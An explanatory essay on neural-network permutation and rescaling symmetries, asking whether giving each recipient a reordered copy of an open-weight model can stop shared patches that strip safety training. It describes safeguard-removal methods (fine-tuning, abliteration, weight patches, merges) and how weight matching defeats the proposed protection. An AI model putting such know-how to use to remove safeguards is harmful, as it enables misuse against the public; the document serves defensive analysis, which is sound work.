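# Permutation symmetry and weight matching: can reordered or rescaled weights separate copies of an open-weight model?

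## What different copies are meant to achieve, and what a holder of the weights can do

Artificial neural networks have permutation symmetry, which means that the neurons in a layer can be reordered without changing what the network computes, as long as their connections move with them. Two parameter files can therefore differ in almost every position and still compute the same function. Weight matching compares the parameters of two networks to find which neurons correspond, so that the reordering can be undone. Researchers mostly use it to average or combine separately trained networks, but it is also relevant to security.

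An open-weight model is one whose parameters any holder can download, read and change. A developer worried about harmful modifications could give each recipient a different symmetry variant, which is a copy with different parameters that computes exactly the same function. Making a variant takes no training and very little computation. The developer would hope that a modification prepared on one copy fails on all the others.

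### Networks, fine-tuning and patches

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets the numbers it multiplies by, which are called weights. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its own weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. A layer's incoming weights form a matrix with one row per neuron, and its outgoing weights form another with one column per neuron.

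Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The layers come in blocks of two parts. The attention part carries information from one token to another through several "heads", each with its own matrices. The feed-forward part works on one token at a time, using one matrix to map the residual stream to a wide row of neurons and a second to map those neurons back to the stream.

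Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples, and it takes little computing power. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh, 2025) estimates that teaching a small model to imitate one person's emails takes a few hours on a graphics card that sells for about $1,200. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a task vector, $\tau = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$, and anyone with the same starting model can add $\tau$ to it to get the tuned model without training. A low-rank adapter stores such a change in fewer numbers. Instead of changing a whole matrix $W$ freely, the trainer learns two thin matrices and adds their product, $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a free change has almost 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072, less than one percent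 as many.

Task vectors and adapters are weight patches, changes that someone publishes for other people to add to their own copies. A patch refers to weights by position, so it can fail on a copy whose neurons have been reordered. For example, suppose an output adds one neuron's value and subtracts a second neuron's, so that the outgoing weights are (1, −1). The patch (−1, 0) turns them into (0, −1) and silences the first neuron. If the neurons are swapped, the new copy has outgoing weights (−1, 1) and behaves exactly as before, but the same patch produces (−2, 1). The neuron that the patch was meant to silence still works, and the other one counts double. Someone who knows about the swap can reorder the patch to (0, −1), which silences the intended neuron again.

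### The idea borrowed from software

Making copies differ is an old idea in computer security. In *SoK* (2014), the usual survey of automated software diversity, Larsen, Homescu and colleagues start from the fact that most people run identical programs. An attacker can download the same program, study it, and turn one flaw into an exploit that works on every machine running it. If each copy differs internally, the attacker has to redo some of the work for every target.

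In *E unibus pluram* (2010), Michael Franz proposed an app store whose compiler builds a unique but functionally identical program for every download. He guessed that the variants would run at most about 5 percent slower. Reordering a network's neurons doesn't slow it, because the matrices stay the same size. Franz also wanted each software update to fit only one copy, so that an adversary who intercepted the update but lacked that copy could learn nothing from it. Larsen and colleagues list the need for customised updates among the unsolved problems of software diversity. An open-weight developer would want this incompatibility, so that an adapter made for one copy wouldn't work on another, although it would obstruct honest users' adapters as much as malicious ones.

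The best-known form of diversity in use is address space layout randomisation. Many exploits need to know where in memory a certain piece of code sits, so the operating system loads the program at a random starting address and the attacker has to guess. Older 32-bit systems had few enough possible addresses that attackers could try them by brute force. Everything within a library also moves by the same amount, so an attacker who learns one address can work out the library's entire layout. Finer-grained schemes shuffle small pieces of code separately, but Larsen and colleagues describe an attack that got around this too, by using JavaScript to read the shuffled code and then assemble an exploit to fit it.

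An attacker can't realistically guess the order of the neurons in a reordered network, because even ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders and real layers have thousands of neurons. But a large number of variants doesn't by itself show that the copies are secure. Larsen and colleagues point out in their survey that two different variants can be vulnerable to the same attack. Leakage is a more serious problem. All the security evaluations in the survey assumed that attackers could not see the effects of the diversification, but a person who has downloaded a model's weights can see all of those effects. Larsen and colleagues treat an attacker who controls both the machine and the program on it as a separate case, the "man at the end". One defence they mention for that case is to make the program depend on a server that rejects old versions, so the attacker has to keep dealing with new variants.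 This defence doesn't work for an open-weight model, which runs without a server.

It seems at least as important that a person who downloads a patch to remove a model's safeguards wants it to work, unlike a victim whose copy of ordinary software is exploited. The downloader will run a conversion program, or send the attacker a copy of their weights, if this helps.

### Why developers want to resist tampering

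*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "tampering" to mean modifications to a model's weights or internal representations, which can undermine its safeguards. Tampering can be deliberate or accidental, as when a company fine-tunes a model on harmless data and the model stops refusing dangerous requests. The team ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences built in, and tried 40 settings for each pair of model and attack. They kept only results in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For every model, at least one attack raised harmful compliance above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

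A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights after releasing them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two cases from OpenAI in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company restored the previous version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Casper and colleagues also report that defences whose inventors claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples tend to last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. They think enough fine-tuning on enough data defeats any safeguard, so a practical defence can only make removing it laborious. If a defence could force attackers to repeat this work for every copy, it would serve that aim well.

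Some developers now assume that tampering will happen and measure the result. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a similar study of the company's Inkling models. It also proposes widening access in stages, for instance through monitored access over the internet, hosted fine-tuning and vetting defenders.

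As of December 2026, no open-weight developer appears to ship a different symmetry variant to each recipient as a protection. Casper and colleagues' five categories of technical safeguards don't include the measure either. The closest measures they cover are watermarks that identify a single instance of a model and hardware locking, which ties a model to particular secure chips. *Quantum-secure multiparty deep learning* (2024) proposes something somewhat similar, but not for open-weight release. In its setting, a server sends a model's weights to clients in a form that reveals only a little about them each time, and it would reorder the neurons before every transmission so that these small disclosures don't accumulate. Those clients never get a full readable copy of the weights, whereas recipients of an open-weight model do.

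### What the holder can see

The holder of an open-weight model can read every parameter of their copy and can run, train or overwrite it unobserved. Hossain and colleagues assume this, as do Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, who exclude only attackers with the resources to train a model from scratch or to distil one (train a new model on the old one's outputs). Rosati and colleagues also distinguish accidental misuse from motivated attack. This distinction could matter a good deal for symmetry variants, because someone who adds a downloaded adapter to the wrong variant and gets gibberish may well give up, while a motivated attacker will look for the reason.

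The holder can usually compare the copy with a related model, either a public base model from which the developer made the variants or another recipient's copy. Any such model with readable weights can serve as the reference for weight matching. A developer could decline to publish a common base, but this would help only until the first recipient uploaded a copy, and people routinely upload copies. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose refusal training somebody had removed. Between January 2024 and March 2026 it found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed versions that people had repackaged from them.

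Mirroring on that scale would also reduce the diversity among copies. If a thousand people download the copy that one recipient uploaded, they all have the same variant, and a single patch works on all of their copies.

### Four things an attacker can pass on

An attacker who finds a way to misuse one copy can share it as an input that misleads the model, a training recipe, a weight patch, or a complete modified model. Separation is the extent to which an attack prepared on one copy fails on another without further work. It can be total for a patch and zero for an input, so a claim that variants protect a model is of little use unless the form of attack is specified. The recipient's reference model must also be specified, because the amount of further work depends on it.

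By definition, a symmetry variant gives the same output as the original for every input, apart from tiny rounding differences, so a prompt that gets past the safeguards of one copy gets past those of all.

People can share a complete modified model regardless of which variant it came from, because the recipient does not need a copy of their own. Once one person has successfully modified their copy, others can download the result without applying a patch. Modified models are very commonly shared this way. Of the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs linked to the removal of safeguards, about two thirds were compressed repackagings made to run on ordinary computers. Among 1,643 software projects built around such models, 43 percent referred in their documentation to Ollama, a tool that downloads a ready-made model with one command.

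A training recipe is a set of instructions for the data, settings and procedure to use. The recipient carries it out on their own copy, so it can adapt to whatever numbers it finds there. Heretic, a program released in late 2025, uses a single command to run abliteration, a technique that finds the directions in a model's internal activity associated with refusing and suppresses them. Before Heretic, producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month, and in the four and a half months after its release they published about 338 a month. One account used it on 72 different model families in 79 days. A recipe that works across unrelated families is unlikely to fail because the weights were reordered within one of them. The effect of rescaling is less clear, because multiplying some weights by a factor and dividing others to compensate can change how training proceeds even though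 the outputs stay the same. A "recipe" that tells the user to delete neuron 1,207 in block 14 is really a patch, and can delete the wrong neuron in a reordered copy.

Different copies are most likely to obstruct an attacker who uses weight patches, because a patch added to the wrong variant changes the wrong weights, as in the example with two neurons. They could also obstruct model merges, which blend the weights of two models position by position. 10a Labs counted 547 merges involving uncensored models. How long the obstacle lasts depends on how hard it is to recover the hidden reordering. Recipients don't need to recover it if the available reference model already does everything they want, because they can patch the reference instead. Matching becomes worthwhile when a copy has something the reference lacks, such as later training that the public base model never had. Even then, a recipient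 needs to match the copy to the base only once, because the same reordering converts every patch published for the base.

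## The changes to a network's weights that leave its outputs unchanged

To convert a patch from one variant to another, a recipient has to undo the developer's changes to the weights. In a transformer, the developer can reorder and rescale neurons, mix the coordinates inside an attention head, and rotate the whole residual stream. In each case, one matrix produces transformed numbers and the next matrix reverses the transformation. This works only if the transformation passes intact through the operation between the two matrices.

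### Reordering neurons

A feed-forward block with input $x$ computes

$$y = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x + b_1).$$

$W_1$ holds the incoming weights and $W_2$ holds the outgoing ones. $b_1$ adds a constant to each neuron's weighted sum, and the activation function $\sigma$ acts on each sum separately.

A permutation matrix $P$ has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a vector by $P$ reorders its entries, and multiplying by the transpose $P^\top$ puts them back, so $P^\top P = I$. Now replace $W_1$ with $PW_1$, $b_1$ with $Pb_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2P^\top$:

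$$W_2P^\top\sigma(PW_1x + Pb_1) = W_2P^\top P\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1).$$

The first step works because $\sigma$ acts on every neuron in the same way, so reordering the neurons before or after applying $\sigma$ gives the same result. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) gives this identity for the feed-forward layers of transformers.

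Take three neurons, two inputs and the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&-1\\-2&1\end{pmatrix},\quad b_1=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&5\end{pmatrix},\quad x=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The neurons' sums are 4, 6 and −2. ReLU turns these into 4, 6 and 0, and the output is 2·4 − 1·6 + 5·0 = 2. Moving the third neuron to the front gives

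$$PW_1=\begin{pmatrix}-2&1\\1&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad Pb_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2P^\top=\begin{pmatrix}5&2&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The sums are now −2, 4 and 6, and the output is 5·0 + 2·4 − 1·6 = 2 again, although eleven of the block's twelve numbers have changed. Reordering $W_1$ and $b_1$ but not $W_2$ would give 2·0 − 1·4 + 5·6 = 26.

### Rescaling neurons

For any $c>0$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. A developer can therefore also multiply a neuron's incoming weights and constant by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$ without changing the network's outputs. With $c=10$, the first neuron in the example has incoming weights (10, 20), a sum of 40 and an outgoing weight of 0.2, so it still contributes 8. A negative factor doesn't work, because it would make this sum negative and ReLU would output 0.

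Other activation functions allow different factors, and *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases. The only rescaling that tanh, an S-shaped function, allows is a change of sign, because $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, allows only reordering.

Many recent open-weight models, including the Llama family, use a gated block called SwiGLU, which has three matrices:

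$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)=z/(1+e^{-z})$. Each neuron now has a row in the gate matrix, a row in the up matrix and a column in the down matrix, and a reordering has to move all three together. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) shows that multiplying a neuron's up row by a factor and dividing its down column by the same factor leaves the output unchanged, but that rescaling the gate row can't be cancelled this way. SiLU(1) is about 0.73 and SiLU(2) about 1.76, so doubling the gate's input from 1 to 2 more than doubles its output. The up value doesn't pass through a nonlinear function before it reaches the down matrix, so here even a negative factor cancels.

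A developer can't blend neurons with each other without changing the network's outputs. *GaugeQuant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) gives two reasons. SiLU acts on each entry separately, so blending its inputs doesn't blend its outputs in the same way, and the entry-by-entry product has a similar problem. Each neuron in a SwiGLU block therefore stays separate in every variant, though its position and the scale of some of its weights may change.

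### Attention heads

An attention head turns each token's vector $x$ into a query $q=W_qx$, a key $k=W_kx$ and a value $v=W_vx$. The product $q_m^\top k_n$ determines the weight of token $n$'s value in the head's output at token $m$. The head averages the values using these weights, and $W_o$ writes the result back to the residual stream.

No activation function acts between $W_q$ and $W_k$, so the developer can use any invertible matrix $A$. Replace $W_q$ with $AW_q$ and $W_k$ with $A^{-\top}W_k$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse:

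$$(Aq_m)^\top(A^{-\top}k_n)=q_m^\top A^\top A^{-\top}k_n=q_m^\top k_n.$$

The value path has the same symmetry. Averaging is linear, so replacing $W_v$ with $BW_v$ and $W_o$ with $W_oB^{-1}$ leaves the layer's output unchanged for any invertible $B$. Reordering the heads also leaves it unchanged, because the layer adds up their outputs. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists all these symmetries for the standard transformer.

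Rotary position encoding rules out most of the changes to query and key weights that would otherwise cancel in the attention score. It divides each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score becomes $q_m^\top R_{n-m}k_n$, where $R_{n-m}$ contains the rotations for the distance between the two tokens. $A$ cancels only if it commutes with these rotations.

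For example, a single pair with $q=(1,1)$ and $k=(3,1)$ has a score of 4. Doubling the first coordinate of the query and halving that of the key gives (2, 1) and (1.5, 1), which also score 4. But if the encoding turns the key by 90 degrees, the original key becomes (−1, 3) and the score is 2, while the altered key becomes (−1, 1.5) and the score is −0.5. Doubling both coordinates of the query and halving both of the key would have kept the score at 2 after the turn.

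*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proved that with rotary encoding, $A$ can only rotate and scale each pair of query and key coordinates as a unit. For a head with 128 coordinates, $A$ then has 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. Rotary encoding doesn't affect the values, so $B$ can still be any invertible matrix.

Many models also save memory by letting several query heads share one key head and one value head, a design called grouped-query attention. If the developer changes the shared key matrix, all the query heads in the group need a matching change to keep the outputs the same. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) derives this constraint for rescaling in Llama-style blocks, which allow one scaling factor per group. Query heads can still swap places within their group, and whole groups can swap with each other.

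### The residual stream

All layers share the residual stream, so a change to its coordinates has to be the same throughout the network. If the developer reorders the coordinates, they must also reorder the columns of every matrix that reads from the stream and the rows of every matrix that writes to it, including the embedding table that supplies each token's first vector.

Normalisation decides what else is possible. Before each attention or feed-forward part, the model rescales the stream to a standard overall size. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm for this:

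$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_i x_i^2}}.$$

The $d$ numbers in $\gamma$ are learned scales, one per coordinate. RMSNorm squares the coordinates, which removes their signs, so the developer can flip the sign of each coordinate separately as well as reorder them. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the average of all the coordinates, and flipping one sign would change that average. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proved that LayerNorm allows only reordering and a single sign flip of the whole stream. A matching program written only for reordering would therefore miss any sign flips in a Llama-style model, which uses RMSNorm.

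The denominator in RMSNorm depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves. But the learned scales can prevent the norm's output from rotating with its input. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, $x=(3,4)$, and a rotation turns it into (5, 0). Both vectors have length 5, and dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). If the scales are (2, 1), the original becomes (1.2, 0.8), which rotates to (1.36, −0.48). No choice of scales can turn (1, 0) into that vector, because scaling leaves the zero unchanged.

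The remedy is to absorb the scales into the next matrix. Replacing a reading matrix $W$ with $W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ and setting the scales to 1 leaves the outputs alone. With $N$ for RMSNorm without its scales and $Q$ for an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), $N(Qx)=Q\,N(x)$, and therefore

$$W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,Q^\top N(Qx)=W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,N(x).$$

Each writing matrix $W$ becomes $QW$, so everything it adds to the stream is rotated too. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for compressing language models, relies on this identity. If a model uses LayerNorm, the developer must first turn it into RMSNorm by moving the subtraction of the average into the neighbouring matrices, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

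If the scales are not absorbed, rotation almost always changes the network's outputs. Sweeney showed that sign flips and reorderings are then the only orthogonal changes that leave the outputs unchanged, provided that no two coordinates have the same scales in every normalisation layer. None of the five public models Sweeney checked had such a pair.

A developer can also move only part of the scales into the next matrix, multiplying $\gamma$ by arbitrary factors and dividing that matrix by them. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, used this to mark individual copies of a model. They note that the changes don't interfere with each other, because each multiplies a matrix from the left or the right. Applying all of them turns a query matrix $W_q$ into $A\,W_q\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,Q^\top$.

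### How many variants there are

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and 14,336 feed-forward neurons per layer. In each layer, 32 query heads share eight key heads and eight value heads, and each head has 128 coordinates. The table shows how much a developer could vary. For orders and signs, it gives the number of bits needed to specify one choice. Scales and rotations vary continuously, so it gives their number of free parameters.

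| Change | Freedom | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Order of feed-forward neurons | 177,268 bits | each layer |
| Scale between up and down matrices | 14,336 parameters | each layer |
| Order of heads and groups | 52 bits | each layer |
| Query–key matrices | 1,024 parameters | each layer |
| Value–output matrices | 131,072 parameters | each layer |
| Order and signs of the residual stream | 47,346 bits | whole model |
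| Rotation of the residual stream (includes the row above) | 8,386,560 parameters | whole model |

The first row is $\log_2(14{,}336!)$. Over 32 layers, the neuron orders alone come to about 5.67 million bits, compared with 256 bits for a strong encryption key.

Reordering a layer's neurons is much easier to undo than encryption, however many orders are possible, because the holder can place one neuron at a time. With a good cipher, a key that is almost right gives no hint that it is close, so an attacker has to try whole keys. A reordered layer is more like a shuffled pack of 52 cards, which has about 226 bits of order but can be sorted in a few minutes because each card shows what it is. Each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 weights of its own, which practically never coincide with another neuron's. Comparing every neuron in a layer with every neuron in the same layer of the reference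 model takes about 206 million comparisons, which a graphics card can do easily.

Rotating the residual stream makes this harder, since the weights that identify a neuron are then in a different basis. The holder has to find the rotation as well, but has a great deal of data to estimate it from. Sweeney reordered the residual stream of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, with sign flips, and recovered the whole change by comparing the two copies' internal activity on 22 tokens of text. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, treat reordering as an attack on their watermark and undo it by finding the most similar weights in the original model.

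The count determines how much data an attacker would need to share. A list of the neuron orders for all 32 layers takes up about 0.7 megabytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the model. Someone who has worked out the orders for one widely copied variant could easily post the list with a patch.

### Rounding, compression and cost

The identities above assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Sweeney measured this effect by applying random reorderings, with sign flips where the model allows them, to seven models at 32-bit precision. The logits (the model's scores for each possible next token) changed by at most 0.000128, and by 0.0000744 for Llama 3.1 8B. As a control, Sweeney also flipped signs in GPT-2, whose LayerNorm doesn't allow it, and the logits changed by 105.8.

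Released models usually have 16-bit weights, which makes rounding more visible. Fernandez and colleagues compared the most likely next token before and after each change in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Reordering changed 0.20 percent of the predictions, rescaling by factors between 0.1 and 10 changed 0.24 percent, and all the changes together altered 1.77 percent. Rescaling probably changes slightly more predictions because it rounds the stored weights, while reordering only moves them. A developer could avoid this rounding by using powers of two as factors, because multiplying an ordinary floating-point number by a power of two is exact unless the result is extremely large or small.

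Compression matters more because quantisation rounds each weight to a coarse grid to store it in perhaps 4 bits. The largest value usually sets the grid's spacing. If a row contains one weight of 7 and many around 0.3, a grid with steps of 1 rounds all the small ones to zero. A rotation can spread the large value over many coordinates or concentrate it, which changes the spacing, so two copies that agree before quantisation can differ noticeably after it.

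Bento and Seabra trained rotations to reduce this error. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse, on one passage of 2,048 tokens. At full precision, their LLaMA-2 7B had a perplexity of 4.08 with or without the rotations. With 4-bit weights, it had 13.22 without them and 5.45 with them. The gap shows how much the basis can matter, but not what a random rotation would do, because these rotations were trained to help. *QuaRot* uses randomised rotations for the same purpose, so a randomly rotated variant may well compress better than the original.

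Reordering is safer than rescaling when weights are rounded. If each row of a matrix has its own rounding grid, reordering doesn't affect the rounding. Some formats use one grid for each block of consecutive weights, so reordering changes which weights share a grid and can change how they are rounded. Most of the uncensored models that 10a Labs counted were compressed repackagings, so many variants in actual use would be only approximately equivalent.

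Fernandez and colleagues needed 3.5 seconds to reorder the weights of the 7-billion-parameter model and 37 seconds for one with 70 billion, without a graphics card. Their slowest change, to the query and key matrices of the larger model, took 106 seconds. Distributing the variants would probably be more trouble than computing them, because a host could no longer serve everyone the same file and users could no longer check a download against one public fingerprint.

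### Whether the list is complete

A matching program searches only for changes its author knows about. If transformers had other symmetries, a developer could use one to make a variant that existing programs can't align. The symmetry would be hard to keep secret, since anyone with the altered weights could study them and others could discover it independently. Still, whether the known symmetries are the only ones has some practical importance.

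For simple networks, mathematicians worked out long ago which weight changes leave the outputs unchanged. Robert Hecht-Nielsen described the reorderings of hidden neurons in 1990. As Sweeney recounts, Héctor Sussmann then proved in 1992 that reordering and sign flips are the only symmetries of a network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, provided no neuron is redundant. A network with three such neurons has exactly $2^3\cdot 3!=48$ equivalent sets of weights. According to Shahverdi and colleagues, later proofs cover deep tanh networks and a broad family of S-shaped activation functions.

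ReLU is harder to analyze, and mathematicians have only partial results for deep networks. One obstacle is the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$. Because of it, two neurons with opposite incoming weights can together pass a signal through as if there were no activation function, which allows more changes to the weights that leave the outputs the same. GELU satisfies the same identity. Shahverdi and colleagues found many such opposite pairs in a small GELU network that they trained to reproduce images, so these pairs can arise in training.

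Redundant neurons allow more of these changes in any network. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can be anything. Theus and colleagues point out that a developer can also split a ReLU neuron in two, giving one part a fraction $\alpha$ of the original and the other part $1-\alpha$. This makes the copy's layer wider unless the original layer had a redundant neuron that the extra one could replace.

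*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that this list is complete for a single layer of plain multi-head attention, and Tran and colleagues prove the same for a single attention layer with rotary encoding. Both proofs assume mild conditions, such as that the heads differ from one another, and practically all trained weights meet them.

Results for stacks of layers are more recent and leave out much of the transformer. In January 2026, Shahverdi and colleagues still called deep attention with softmax, the function that turns scores into averaging weights, an open problem. Konda settled a version of it in October, in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026). For almost all weights, the outputs of a stack of single-head softmax layers determine the combined effect of all the value matrices, as well as each layer's query–key product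 in the coordinates of the original input. Konda's layers have no feed-forward blocks, normalisation or residual connections. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) shows how to identify multi-head attention from a limited number of test inputs, but also omits feed-forward blocks and LayerNorm.

Konda also found that identification from outputs becomes numerically harder with depth, because later layers leave progressively weaker traces in the outputs. Someone who has the weights can avoid this problem by multiplying the matrices together. As of December 2026, no proof appears to cover a complete transformer, with residual connections, normalisation and gated feed-forward blocks.

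## Proofs about what symmetry variants still share: outputs and training

Symmetry variants compute the same function, so an input that misleads one misleads them all. Attackers who can read a model's weights often search for such inputs by calculating how slight changes to the input would change the output. These calculations give the same results on every variant, so the search takes the same path. Rounding can change the outcome only for inputs that barely mislead the model.

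### Copies that resist each other's inputs

A developer can stop an input from working on other copies only by changing the function the model computes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried this with image classifiers in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*. They imagine a seller who supplies many buyers, one of whom is malicious. This buyer searches their own copy for adversarial examples, which are images changed so slightly that they still show the same thing, but the classifier gets them wrong. For instance, the buyer could test a self-driving car thousands of times and then doctor a road sign so that other people's cars misread it. If all buyers have identical copies, an attack that works on one copy always works on the others.

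The seller could train a new classifier for each buyer from a different random start, but this took about 3,800 seconds per copy in tests by Zhang and colleagues. They instead modify the scores that a trained classifier gives to each possible answer. One method adds a second set of scores, which depends on how the image matches secret patterns that differ for each copy. The other gives each class a secret partner and adds a fraction of the partner's score to its own. They call the second method permutation-based, but it reorders classes rather than neurons, and it changes the outputs.

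Suppose the original classifier gives an image 0.9 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0 for truck, and each copy adds to every class's score 0.8 times the original score of a partner class. In copy A, cat's partner is truck, dog's is cat and truck's is dog, so the scores become 0.9 for cat, 0.82 for dog and 0.08 for truck. In copy B, cat's partner is dog, dog's is truck and truck's is cat, so the scores become 0.98, 0.1 and 0.72. Both copies answer "cat". If an attacker alters the image so that the original scores would be 0.8, 0.2 and 0, copy A's scores become 0.8, 0.84 and 0.16, and it answers "dog". Copy B's become 0.96, 0.2 and 0.64, and it still answers "cat".

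Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and German traffic signs (43 classes). They ran three attacks that use only the classifier's answers. The table shows average accuracy and the share of successful adversarial examples that also fooled another copy, from the least to the most transferable attack.

| Method | Accuracy, photographs | Carried over | Accuracy, traffic signs | Carried over |
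|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 96.3% | 5.5–27.0% | 95.8% | 5.4–7.8% |
| Partner classes | 94.0% | 20.5–34.0% | 95.1% | 7.9–19.8% |
| Secret patterns | 94.5% | 2.5–9.2% | 95.3% | 0.5–8.4% |

The secret patterns worked about as well as separate training or better, and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. But Zhang and colleagues assume that buyers can only query their copies, because the model runs on a server or in tamper-proof hardware. A buyer who could read the parameters would find the original classifier intact inside the copy, next to the extra component. Zhang and colleagues also simulated buyers who pool several copies. The attacks carried over more often as the number of colluders grew, though the increase was gradual.

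*Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker can read the weights of old versions but not of the current one. The owner deploys one version at a time and replaces it when it leaks. To make the versions differ, the owner adds artificial images to the training data, which teach each version some features irrelevant to its task. Ding and colleagues trained 50 candidates per task and picked a sequence of eight that resisted attacks built on earlier versions. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.1 to 91.4 percent. Attacks built on one version succeeded against another 19 percent of the time on average, compared with 13 percent for skin-cancer images and 2 percent for faces.

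The protection weakened considerably as more versions leaked. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with all seven earlier versions succeeded against the eighth 75.2 percent of the time. That fell to 22.5 percent when the owner also filtered out inputs that looked like attacks on old versions, but a holder of an open-weight model could turn that filter off. The defenses in both studies protect one person's copy from somebody else. A holder who wants to misuse their own copy can search for a new input on that copy, whatever function it computes.

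### Why training gives matching results

A recipient may also fine-tune their variant. Reordering the neurons doesn't make this harder, because the same training produces the same model with its neurons in a different order.

Put all the network's parameters into one long vector $\theta$. Let $L(\theta)$ be the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on some training examples. The matrix $P$ carries out the whole reordering, including the matching changes in the next layer. Since the outputs are the same, so is the loss:

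$$L(P\theta)=L(\theta)\quad\text{for every }\theta.$$

Training uses the gradient $\nabla L$, which lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\theta$ gives $P^\top\nabla L(P\theta)=\nabla L(\theta)$ by the chain rule. A permutation matrix is orthogonal, so $PP^\top=I$, and multiplying by $P$ gives

$$\nabla L(P\theta)=P\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

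The variant's gradient is therefore the original's gradient in the new order. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple $\eta$ of the gradient from the parameters:

$$P\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(P\theta)=P\big(\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta)\big).$$

After one training step, the variant is still the original reordered by $P$. By induction, the same is true after every later step. If training takes the original from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_T$, it takes the variant from $P\theta_0$ to $P\theta_T$, so the two trained models also compute the same function.

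For the input (2, 1), the three neurons in the previous section's network have values 4, 6 and 0. Their outgoing weights are (2, −1, 5), so the output is 2. Suppose the desired output is 7, the loss is half the squared error, and training changes only the outgoing weights. The gradient is the error, −5, times the neurons' values, or (−20, −30, 0). With $\eta=0.01$, the weights become (2.2, −0.7, 5) and the output rises to 4.6. In the variant with the third neuron moved to the front, the weights are (5, 2, −1) and the gradient is (0, −20, −30). The weights become (5, 2.2, −0.7), and the output again rises to 4.6.

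Most training programs add momentum, stepping along a running average of past gradients. This average is a weighted sum, so if each gradient is reordered, the average is too. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights by the same factor at each step, also commutes with reordering.

For an exact match, the two runs must use the same examples in the same order and start with matching momentum, which is normally zero. If training uses dropout, it must drop corresponding neurons in both runs. Low-rank adapters must also start with matching values. If the variant's matrix is $P_1WP_2^\top$, the adapter factors $B$ and $A$ on the original correspond to $P_1B$ and $AP_2^\top$ on the variant. Usually $B$ starts at zero and $A$ at random.

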